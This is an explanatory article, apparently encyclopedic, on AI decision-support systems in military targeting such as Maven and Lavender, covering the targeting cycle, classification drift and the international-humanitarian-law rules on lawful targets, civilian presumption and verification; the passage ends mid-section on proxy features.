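# AI decision-support systems in military targeting and how target categories change

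## What do AI decision-support systems do in military targeting?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to help people decide, for example by proposing or ranking targets, but leaves the decision to a human. Armed forces use these systems to search satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and other intelligence for people and objects they might attack. Officers then approve or reject the software's proposals. Journalists and researchers have described such systems in the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran.

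AI decision-support systems help sort people, buildings and vehicles into targets and non-targets. Mistakes can kill civilians, and a correct classification can become wrong within a year.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Computers have helped with military decisions for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It follows fixed rules and always gives the same answer to the same input. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from many examples. This makes them more adaptable, but it is often hard to trace how an input led to an output.

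In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish three kinds of output: description (flagging relevant information), prediction (where enemy troops will move) and recommendation (nominating a target). An AI decision-support system might produce only one of them. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) define these systems more narrowly. Under their definition, a system must also automate some of the steps that follow a decision, share its data with other users and connect directly to existing military systems, so a program that only labelled images would not qualify.

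An autonomous weapon, unlike a decision-support system, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. It need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it, so preventing harm depends largely on whether that person can and does challenge the output.

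A system's settings can determine whether it supports an operator's decision or engages targets on its own. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. Targeting software can also come close to operating without a human decision. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports, from conversations with the data company Palantir in May 2026, that its customers could automate parts of its software to the point where an operator approves a target and the software connects sensor to weapon. That would still be decision support, but the operator would only give a single approval.

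For this reason, Nadibaidze and colleagues keep the usual term but warn against assuming that the systems only support decisions. A system that ranks candidate targets also influences which ones an officer looks at. The officer still makes a real decision, but about a list that someone else's software drew up.

### Maven and comparable systems

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to label drone imagery. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the platform puts many streams of intelligence on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search live satellite and drone feeds and put a yellow box around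 each possible target. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, lists military vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles among the objects the software identifies. On one screen, a user can select a boxed object, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Language models let users ask the system questions in ordinary English.

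Maven has spread quickly. By early 2026 every US combatant command, the regional and functional headquarters that run American operations, had licences for it. In March the deputy secretary of defence ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a long-term place in the budget. By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, quoted in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Officials were also extending it to supply and budget data. NATO acquired its own version in March 2025, according to Janes, a defence publisher.

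Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender as comparable systems, though with substantial differences between them. Lavender reportedly gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Another Israeli program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerts operators when a person on the target list reaches home. Both descriptions come from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine that relied on unnamed sources. The legal scholar Renato Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, uses them as illustrations but cautions that their factual basis is disputed.

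### The targeting cycle

An armed force finds, checks and attacks targets in a repeated sequence called the targeting cycle, whatever software it has. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a doctrine manual for all the US services, divides the cycle into six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance. Staff develop and prioritise targets, then work out which weapons or other means would suit each one. The commander approves a list and assigns forces to it. Units plan and carry out the missions, and staff assess the effects. The phases can overlap, and the next cycle starts from the assessment's findings.

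Target development, the second phase, is the usual route onto a target list. Analysts open an electronic folder on a building, a unit or a person and add intelligence until they have enough to meet the operational and legal requirements for an attack. A board then validates the candidate by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's orders on when it may shoot). A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on how forces may attack it. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list, which staff are supposed to update continuously.

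This procedure has weaknesses even as written. Review by the wider intelligence agencies is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander thinks are especially likely to be mischaracterised, or that may have both civilian and military uses. Regional commands also keep databases of targets for possible wars. Each entry, called a target record, sets out what a site or person is and why a force may attack it, and it can be years old when fighting starts.

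Blanchard and Bruun think the use of AI to set a campaign's overall aims is still more aspiration than reality. Reported uses begin with target development, where a system may nominate a person as a target because their pattern of daily behaviour resembles that of existing suspects. Other tools help to choose munitions, estimate harm to civilians or assess a strike afterwards.

Military staff handle targets through deliberate or dynamic targeting, depending on the time available. They use deliberate targeting when they can fit a target into a plan. For American air power, the planning cycle takes about 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's missions, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Dynamic targeting is for targets that were identified too late for the plan or were never in one, and it usually takes place within the current 24 hours. Both kinds of target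 can be fixed or mobile, as the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* cautions. For example, staff may plan an attack on a moving convoy or find a building they had not planned to attack. Under American doctrine, staff should apply the same general rigour to both kinds, but they may know a dynamic target in less detail when they attack it.

### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

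American forces divide the attack itself into six steps. For a target already in the plan, they use these steps to confirm, change or cancel earlier decisions. They have to classify a new target entirely within the six steps.

In the find step, staff detect something that might be a target. Software now does more in this step than in any other. Computer-vision models scan the feeds without tiring and label what they detect, and analysts review the labels. Staff may then pursue the candidate at once, pass it to the deliberate targeting process, keep watching it, discard it or enter it on the no-strike list. In the fix step, they point more sensors at the candidate to establish what it is and exactly where it is. Maven helps by overlaying radar, video and signals intelligence on the map, while the analyst remains responsible for accepting or rejecting the software's label.

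That review takes time, and some officers want to do less of it. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, written at the US Army War College, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff expect that in a large war one sweep by space-based sensors could yield thousands of candidate targets, far more than the available analysts could recheck. They propose a controller that would let detections skip this recheck when the model has high confidence in them and the commander is willing to accept the risk. A human would still have to authorise every attack, but the authorising officer could be the first person to look at the target.

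Tracking means keeping the target under observation until the attack is over. Software can follow a vehicle from one image to the next, and the Where's Daddy? system reportedly follows phones. Because sensors are scarce, the commander's priorities determine which targets get them.

The fourth step, confusingly also called "target", includes the decision to attack. Staff check the target once more against the law and the rules of engagement, look for restrictions, estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon. Maven provides a ranked list of the forces that could carry out the strike. An officer acting under the commander's guidance then approves the strike. Lowrance and colleagues would automate much else but reserve this approval for humans.

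Once a human has approved, Maven sends the target data and firing orders to artillery units, so no one has to retype them, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Until the attack is over, the force is meant to keep checking for changes that would affect the decision. In the final step, staff use sensor feeds, with some help from software, to judge whether the weapon hit and what it did, and they may recommend a second strike.

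Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Palantir also maintains that people select and approve the targets. Both statements are consistent with the procedure in doctrine and concern who has the authority to decide, but neither addresses how much that person knows about the target.

### From a legal category to one building

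The six steps are in chronological order, but they are less helpful for tracing the source of a wrong classification. Wolf's analytical framework is better for this because it divides the use of an AI decision-support system into stages, each of which can go wrong in its own way. He does not claim that any state organises its targeting this way. A hypothetical warehouse on the edge of a town shows how the stages work.

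The first stage is legal qualification, which means deciding that a force may lawfully attack a person, an object or a whole class of them. Before anyone looks at the warehouse, the commander and the legal advisers decide that buildings in which the enemy stores ammunition are military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Wolf finds few signs that states use or plan to use AI at this stage, and nothing in the reporting on Lavender suggests that it substantially helped decide which groups were lawful targets. An error at this stage is a human error, and it affects every later stage. If the force had qualified "all buildings owned by firms that trade with the enemy army" as military objectives, software that identified those buildings perfectly would still select civilian buildings.

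Next the force chooses a method of classification. Analysts could examine images of every large building in the district themselves, or software could scan all the images and pass the most likely targets to an analyst. Each method has its own rate of false positives, which are civilians or civilian objects wrongly classified as targets. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why the software's rate must be higher. With software, the same number of analysts can certainly cover many more buildings.

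In the third stage, the force chooses features. The feature that matters in law is the ammunition inside the building, which satellites cannot see. The force therefore relies on proxy features, which are observable traits that it takes as signs of a status it cannot observe directly, such as trucks that arrive at night, guards on the gate, and phones that have previously been at known depots. But a food wholesaler in wartime may also take deliveries at night and post guards against looters. The force must also set a threshold, the score above which the system proposes a building as a target.

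The next step is classification, which means deciding whether this particular building belongs to the class. Suppose the warehouse scores 0.83 and the threshold is 0.80. The software proposes it, and an analyst has to confirm or reject the proposal. Wolf describes two ways to do this. The analyst can look at some of the same data and judge whether the result seems plausible, or can check a feature the software did not use, such as an entry in a business register. The second check adds new information, while the first may only repeat the software's assessment with less data and less time.

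Identification and location come last. For a building, this means confirming that the one about to be struck is the one in the file. A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform classifies, identifies and locates the target in one look. Software that classifies from stored data separates classification from identification, sometimes by days, so identification needs its own check. Even if a warehouse really is full of shells, the bomb may fall on the similar building next door. Wolf gives the real case of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which NATO struck during the Kosovo war because it mistook the embassy for a different building.

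These stages correspond loosely to those in the doctrine. Legal qualification belongs to target development and validation, while classification and identification happen mostly in the find and fix steps. The legal duty of verification requires attackers to do everything feasible to check before an attack that a target is a military objective. In Wolf's reading, this duty covers all of these stages, not only the moment when an analyst looks at the screen.

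### Classification drift

The warehouse example covers one pass through the stages, but forces reuse their rules, models and files over the course of a war. Classification drift occurs when a force changes whom or what it treats as a target over time, or when a target record stays the same while the person or place it describes changes. The term is descriptive and has no legal standing. A change in classification can be correct, such as when the enemy moves ammunition into a warehouse that had been empty.

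Drift can arise in four ways. The rule may change, as when commanders extend the class from ammunition depots to fuel stores and a warehouse full of diesel becomes a target. The label or the threshold may change, as when lowering the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.70 brings in buildings that the same rule and software excluded a week earlier. The data or the model may change, because engineers retrain the software or a source of phone data is lost, and the same warehouse then gets a different score. Finally, the world may change without the record being updated, as when the army clears out its shells and a food wholesaler moves in, but the database still lists the building as an ammunition depot.

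## When does the law allow a person or object to be classified as a target?

The food wholesaler's warehouse is a civilian building even if a database lists it as an ammunition depot, because its legal status depends on the facts at the time of an attack. Under the principle of distinction in the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, a force must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets out these rules most fully.

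The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the Protocol, as *Sources, Scope and Application of the Law on Legitimate Targets* points out, so the treaty did not bind the attackers in Gaza or Iran, but customary law did. Customary law consists of rules that bind every state because states generally follow them and regard them as law. Much of the Protocol is customary law, though lawyers disagree about which parts. They disagree least about the definition of a military objective in Article 52(2). In 2000 the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's review of NATO's bombing campaign treated this definition as generally accepted, according to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, and the United States has ratified two weapons protocols that use it.

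### Military objectives

The 1949 conventions mentioned military objectives without defining them. *Legitimate Military Objectives* traces the binding definition to Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, which sets a two-part test. An object must, by its nature, location, purpose or use, make an "effective contribution to military action", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Every other object is civilian. Sassòli and Cameron (2006) observe that the treaty does not positively define civilian objects, so a building needs no particular civilian function to be protected, and the attacker has to find a reason to treat it as military.

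An object contributes to military action by its nature if it is inherently military, such as a tank or an army headquarters. Location covers places that matter because of where they are, so a mountain pass on an army's only line of retreat can be a military objective even before any soldiers reach it. Use means how the object is being used now, so a hotel can become a military objective when an army houses troops there. Purpose means intended future use. If a government has ordered the conversion of a passenger ship into a troop carrier, the ship can be a military objective before any soldiers board.

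Purpose is probably the easiest of the four criteria to interpret too broadly, since almost any large building could serve an army one day. The attacker needs evidence that the enemy actually intends to use the building militarily. The fact that troops have occupied several schools in a district does not show that anyone plans to occupy the next one. A statistical forecast that buildings of a certain type tend to end up in military hands does not show intention either.

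The second part of the test excludes speculative and political gains. Lowering civilian morale is not a military advantage. An object can pass the first part and fail the second. For example, a bridge may still carry supplies to a garrison that has agreed to surrender in the morning, but destroying it tonight would give the attacker no military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether inherently military objects such as tanks must be checked against the second part every time or pass it automatically.

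Because both parts depend on current circumstances, a building can become a military objective and lose that status several times in one war. The warehouse becomes a military objective when the army moves its shells in. It becomes civilian again, without any notice from the owner, once the shells have gone and the army has no plan to return. Past military use can justify suspicion and a closer look, but not an attack. A bridge or pass may lose its importance when the front moves. Objects that are military by nature keep their status longest. Empty barracks usually remain a military objective, but barracks that the authorities have turned into a school do not. Standing next to a base, as the school in Minab did, does not make a school a military objective.

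Hospitals have special protection on top of these rules. A hospital can lose it only if someone uses the building for acts outside its medical role that are harmful to the enemy. Even then, the attacker must normally give a warning first and allow a reasonable time for the misuse to stop.

### Combatants and civilians who take part in fighting

In a war between states, members of the armed forces are combatants, apart from medical and religious staff. The enemy may attack a combatant at any time, including a clerk at a desk or a soldier asleep in barracks, because the legal basis for attack is membership in the armed forces, not what the person is doing. An exception is soldiers who are *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), who include prisoners, those who have surrendered and those too badly wounded or ill to fight. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen,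 2025) explains that whether an attacker broke the rule protecting them depends on what he or she reasonably believed at the time.

Article 51(3) protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaty does not define direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance on it in 2009, which does not bind states but is where most discussions start. Under the guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects. The harm must follow from the act in one causal step, or the act must be an integral part of a coordinated operation that causes the harm. The act must also be designed to support one side to the detriment of the other. This last condition depends on the act's objective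 purpose, not the person's state of mind, so someone forced to take part can meet it. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is participating directly, but one who drives it from the factory to a port is not. The lorry is a military objective on both trips.

The driver regains protection after returning from the front. A classification on this basis is therefore valid for hours, and a file that still lists the driver as a target a week later is out of date unless there is new evidence.

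This rule works for a farmer who lays a single mine, but full-time fighters in an armed group would regain protection each time they went home if they counted as ordinary civilians. The ICRC therefore proposed the concept of a "continuous combat function", a lasting role in an organised armed group that involves direct participation in hostilities, including planning or commanding attacks. Someone with such a role loses protection for as long as they hold it, even at home. Under the ICRC's guidance, recruiters, financiers, propagandists and cooks who work for the group but have no combat role remain civilians.

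### Is membership of an armed group enough?

The United States rejects the ICRC's limit. It holds that a force may attack people who belong to an enemy armed group, formally or in practice, without showing that each one has a combat role. Several of the experts whom the ICRC consulted also disagreed with the guidance. Kenneth Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' top lawyer, made perhaps the strongest case against it in 2010. He argued that a state's army cook is a lawful target at any time, so exempting an armed group's cook gives an advantage to the side that already benefits from hiding among civilians. Another argument is practical: members of armed groups change roles, so a cook can be given a rifle at short notice, and the opposing force rarely knows enough about a group's internal organisation to tell which members fight.

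The ICRC's best reply is that membership of an armed group is often harder to establish than membership of a state's forces. A state's soldiers enlist, appear on a payroll and wear a uniform, so their membership is formal and usually visible to an enemy. Many armed groups have none of these markers, so their opponents infer membership from associations, family ties or work for a movement that may also run schools and collect taxes. If membership alone makes someone a target, civilians mistaken for members can be attacked. Under a test based on what a person does for the group, the attacker at least looks for conduct that would justify an attack.

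Israel's Supreme Court took a position between the two in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It treated members of militant organisations as civilians, but read direct participation broadly enough to include people who plan attacks or send others to carry them out. It excluded people who only sell the group food or give it general logistical help. The court held that a person who has made such an organisation a "home" does not regain protection by resting between attacks. It also required well-founded information about each person's identity and activities.

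Watkin's parity argument is hard to answer where a group has ranks, uniforms and a payroll. Where it has none of these, the ICRC's concern about evidence seems stronger, because an attacker who cannot determine people's roles will often struggle to determine whether they are members. The choice of rule can also matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose a group has 10,000 members, 6,000 of them with a combat role. A program that identified every member perfectly would make no errors under the membership rule, but under the ICRC's rule, 40% of the people it proposed as targets would be civilians, who are protected from attack unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities at the time.

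In Wolf's account of the reporting on Lavender, the system looked for people active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. That category excludes the movements' civil employees, but it is closer to a test of membership than to one of continuous combat function.

### War economies, dual-use objects and hostile groups

States also disagree about economic targets. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, its main legal guidance for American forces, counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as possible military objectives, as well as those that directly support the fighting. On this view, an export industry can be a target if it pays for the war. The reasoning is that an army without money soon runs out of weapons, so destroying the source of the money may make many battles unnecessary. To support this view, American lawyers cite the Union's destruction of Confederate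 cotton in the Civil War. American aircraft have also bombed oil facilities and cash stores belonging to the Islamic State group.

The ICRC and many states and scholars regard the link between revenue and military action as too remote. Nearly all economic activity sustains a government at war to some extent, at least through taxes, so the category has no obvious boundary. An article on Just Security, an American legal site, takes a narrower view than the Manual. It argues that economic importance alone does not make infrastructure a target, and that an attack on it must offer a definite military advantage. If a force adopted the wider category, software that searched for fuel tankers could propose as targets those that supply an export terminal as well as those that supply tanks.

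Dual-use objects, such as power stations, bridges and telephone networks, serve both soldiers and civilians. The law has no intermediate category for them. If the military use is enough to pass the two-part test, the object is a military objective. An attack on it must still satisfy the rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b), which prohibits attacks whose expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how much of the later harm counts, such as deaths in a hospital that has lost electricity. They also disagree about what the "object" is when fighters use one flat in an apartment block. If it is the whole block, damage to the other flats may not count in the proportionality assessment, although harm to the people in them still does.

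Whether an object is a lawful target can depend on the reason for attacking it, as with NATO's 1999 attack on the Serbian state television building in Belgrade. The tribunal's review found the attack acceptable insofar as it aimed to disrupt a network that also carried military communications. It doubted that stopping propaganda alone would have justified the attack.

Another disagreement concerns groups that a commander has declared hostile. Under American rules of engagement, once a competent authority has made this declaration, soldiers may attack the group's members as soon as they have positively identified them, without first seeing a threatening act. Wolf treats this as an example of collective legal qualification, and notes a debate about whether the law instead requires a case-by-case analysis. A declaration changes little for a state's army, since its soldiers are already targets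 by status. For a loosely organised group, soldiers or software must then determine who belongs to the group rather than who poses a threat, using whatever evidence they have, often the proxy features in the warehouse example.

### The presumption of civilian status

Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools. If there is doubt about whether such an object is being used for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. This rule is narrower than the one for people because it does not cover doubt about objects such as a disused army bunker.

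Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule for persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops.

The United States long went further and denied that customary law presumes people to be civilians. The December 2016 edition of the *Law of War Manual* stated that there was "no legal presumption of civilian status", according to Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War*. The Pentagon's lawyers worried that a presumption would encourage fighters to pose as civilians, putting real civilians at greater risk. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the concern that it would "tend to undermine respect for the law of war".

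Pressure for a change came partly from Congress. Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Dick Durbin sent the Pentagon's general counsel eight proposed revisions, according to a post on practical concerns in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series. In July 2023 the Pentagon rewrote the passage to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to the Pentagon's announcement in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

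The practical effect of this change is less clear. The new text calls the presumption a starting point for a commander's good-faith judgment, and the US Department of Defense stressed that the law still allows commanders to act "at the speed of relevance". Lawfare discusses an argument that the old Manual already contained the presumption in substance. However, according to the same article, a deskbook from the Army's legal school still denies that the United States applies the presumption to objects as a matter of law. It requires the same good-faith test for every target and cites the section that the Pentagon added in 2023. A commander who followed the Manual's main text would therefore presume that a house of uncertain status was civilian, while one trained from the deskbook might see no legal duty to do so.

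The 2023 text appears to be still in force in late 2026, because no replacement is publicly known. But the Pentagon can rewrite the Manual without going to Congress, and it has changed related policies. In April 2026 it revised its joint targeting doctrine without publishing the new version. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the revision adds material on limiting civilian harm but also envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

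The Pentagon has also cut the staff who could help to resolve doubts and who are most likely to notice when the Manual's presumption should apply. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled commanders in early 2025 about reducing the military's civilian-protection programme. Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists and warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification" without them. Hegseth left only a handful of people in the programme, though the Pentagon may now partly revive it.

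### Verification and feasible precautions

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify the target, even if no doubts have arisen. They must also check that the target has no special protection, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably part of customary law, in civil wars as well as wars between states. According to the Yugoslavia tribunal's review, this duty requires a commander to set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on potential targets, and to direct the force to use its available technical means to identify them.

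"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. This makes the duty to take precautions unusual, because a state can decline a precaution on the basis of its military burden, which would not excuse a deliberate attack on a civilian house. The burden might be a delay, extra analysts, greater danger to its own troops or a higher chance that the target escapes. Wolf reads the rule as requiring a precaution to be considered feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military burden. He adds that this comparison need not use the same standard as the proportionality rule.

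A refinement to a system might halve the number of civilians it wrongly proposes as targets but delay its use by a month. If two in every ten proposals are wrong, the refinement prevents 100 errors per 1,000 proposals. If one in every hundred is wrong, it prevents five. The delay could be legally required at the higher error rate but not at the lower one. Without knowing the error rate, a commander cannot judge how much this or any other precaution would help, so Wolf's first precaution for a system that uses proxy features is to measure it.

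Danger to the attacker's own troops is harder to weigh. Wolf imagines a force that investigates a factory thoroughly, then bombs from high altitude to protect its pilots. The pilots hit a similar civilian factory by mistake. Flying lower might have prevented this, but it might also have got a crew killed. The treaty does not specify how much weight to give each risk.

Better software can also make more precautions feasible. The ICRC reports the argument that decision-support systems could help forces comply with the law by analysing more of the relevant information faster. If a program can compare a target record with last month's satellite images in a few seconds, a commander will struggle to justify skipping the comparison.

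### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a targeting decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. Watson (2026) writes in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that commanders must apply the rules in good faith even under uncertainty and time pressure. Trabucco and Larsen trace the reasonable-commander standard to the post-war trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. The judges at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge, though not on others, because the destruction had seemed necessary to him given the information he had.

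In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces during the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal based its test for proportionality on whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander who ignores available information therefore fails the test, even if he or she acts in good faith.

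The same judgment limits the effect of the presumption of civilian status in a criminal trial. An attacker who is in doubt about a person's status must treat that person as a civilian. But to convict the attacker, prosecutors must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. In many mistaken attacks, the attacker should therefore have held back but would not be convicted.

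### Does the law require a particular level of certainty?

Neither the treaty nor the Galić judgment gives the required level of certainty as a percentage. American rules of engagement have used "reasonable certainty", and the Obama administration required "near certainty" for some drone strikes away from active battlefields. The Obama standard was a policy rather than a legal requirement, and it also had no number attached.

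The rules cannot require complete certainty that a person is a lawful target, because hardly any attack would then be lawful. As Wolf points out, even a uniform only makes it highly probable that the person wearing it is a soldier. A probability just above 50 per cent also seems too low. A force that attacked people whenever it was 51 per cent sure they were lawful targets could expect nearly half of its victims to be civilians, which is difficult to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status. Wolf adds that using a system with an extremely high rate of false positives may amount to an indiscriminate attack under Article 51(4) if no human corrects them.

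Between these extremes, the required certainty probably varies with the situation, in which case no single percentage could express the standard. The ICRC's 2009 guidance refers to the intelligence available, the urgency of the decision and the harm a mistake would cause to either side. A sentry with three seconds to judge a lorry speeding towards a checkpoint may act on weaker evidence than a planner with a week to study a house.

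Software still needs a threshold, and someone has to choose it. Wolf asks what probability is enough and leaves it to the commander to balance the risk of wrongly flagging civilians against the risk of missing fighters. Numerical cutoffs have already raised concerns in applying the proportionality rule. Some militaries use a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", which lets an officer approve a strike without going to a higher authority if expected civilian deaths are below a set number. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that such a cutoff replaces a judgment about each attack with a fixed benchmark, which commanders may then rubber-stamp. A certainty threshold could have the same effect, because an analyst who sees that a person has scored above it may stop asking whether the evidence is good enough for this particular attack.

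The reasonable-commander test developed around individual decisions, and it is not obvious how a court would apply it to a batch of targets with a known error rate. Suppose tests show that nine in ten of a system's proposals are correct. An officer might reasonably believe that any one of them is a lawful target, but an officer who approves 1,000 of them without further checks knows in advance that about 100 are probably civilians.

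### What AI does to the standard

The legal test has not changed. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, it still applies whichever formula for human control a state prefers. The disagreement is about how relying on AI affects a commander's chances of meeting it.

Trabucco and Larsen expect AI to raise the level of certainty people demand. As systems become more accurate, mistakes once attributed to the unavoidable uncertainty of war may start to look careless. They think this could make some commanders overcautious and others too trusting. They argue that a commander who has reason to doubt a system's reliability must stop using it, even if superiors have ordered its use. They also argue that commanders cannot escape blame by pointing to a system's recommendation, because humans authorise the attack.

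Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, focus on whether humans still make the decisions that the standard is meant to govern. Drawing on Israel's reported use of AI since October 2023, they argue that these systems now help identify, select and nominate targets, and can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They therefore reject the view that the systems are harmless because they only assist. Speed, system errors and cognitive biases could then lead to violations, they argue, especially of the duty to take precautions. Dorsey, citing this work, describes target lists so long that staff skip verification. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, Dorsey, Bo and colleagues describe human control over such systems as often superficial.

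These two positions are compatible, because outsiders may expect more certainty from a force with better tools while its officers have less time to achieve it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points to the American campaign against Iran, in which forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, with AI helping to generate and prioritise them. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. To maintain that pace, a force must complete its checks at the same rate. The figure does not show that staff failed to verify any particular target, and many may have been in the files for years.

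A commander might argue that longer checks were not feasible in the time available. This argument is persuasive when the enemy sets the pace, for example by preparing to launch missiles, but much weaker when the attacker has chosen to generate targets faster than its analysts can review them. If Wolf is right that the duty to verify extends to the choice of method, the force must also justify that choice.

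## How does software sort people and objects into targets and non-targets?

Most classification software takes data about a vehicle, building or person, calculates how closely the data resemble those on known targets, and proposes whatever scores above a threshold. The quality of the evidence varies much more than this procedure. A photograph can show a tank directly, but phone records show at most that someone behaves a bit like people whom analysts already believe to be fighters. An officer who approves 1,000 proposed targets therefore needs to know how the software chose them to estimate how many are probably wrong.

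### Image recognition

To build an image-recognition model, developers collect thousands of satellite or drone pictures. People draw a box around each object of interest and label it, for example as a tank, a lorry or a missile launcher. A training program runs the pictures through the model, compares the model's boxes and labels with the human ones, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the model responds to visual features that nobody listed for it, such as edges, shadows and the outline of a turret.

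Given a new picture, the model draws boxes around the objects it detects and gives each box a class and a score, such as "tank, 0.91". The software shows analysts the boxes that score above a set threshold. A score of 0.91 does not necessarily mean that 91% of such boxes contain tanks. Developers have to measure how often boxes with that score are correct, using pictures whose contents they know, and the result may no longer hold once the season, the camera or the enemy's camouflage changes.

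Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Saying "AI"* that vision models can recognise weapons, soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds. One of their examples is Palantir's MetaConstellation, which detects and tracks vehicles, structures and changes in terrain. These categories are based on appearance and only partly match the legal ones. A tank is military by nature, so recognising one correctly settles most of the legal question. Image recognition can also find lorries and warehouses that might be targets, but the evidence of their military use has to come from elsewhere.

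### Scoring people

Software that scores people uses records of their calls, messages, contacts and movements. In February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, outlined the steps at a conference in Tel Aviv. The Jerusalem Post identifies him only as Colonel Yoav. His unit starts with "original subgroups" of people and identifies their close personal connections. It then calculates relevant features, ranks the results, sets thresholds and uses intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm. He said the new methods helped produce 200 new targets during the ten-day Gaza war of May 2021. In Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he describes a system that starts from a list of previously incriminated people and finds other "dangerous people" within seconds, a task that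 used to take hundreds of investigators several weeks.

In a hypothetical case, a plumber's number appears in the phone of a known member of an armed group, which puts the plumber in the close circle. The software records several features: how often the two speak, which group chats they share, how often the plumber has changed phones and where the phone is at night. A formula derived from data on known members combines these features into a single score, say 62 out of 100. The software proposes the plumber as a target if officers have set the threshold at 60, but not if they have set it at 70.

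Some systems start with the contacts of known members. Fighters are probably more common among these contacts than in the general population, but the contacts also include relatives, doctors and customers. Other systems reportedly score everyone. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* describes Lavender this way, although the Israeli military calls it a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

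### Determinative and proxy features

Wolf distinguishes two kinds of feature that software can use. One is the legally determinative feature, the fact that makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. Software that could detect this fact directly would classify people on the same basis that lawyers used to decide the class could lawfully be targeted. It could still make errors, such as mistaking a crate of tools for a crate of shells.

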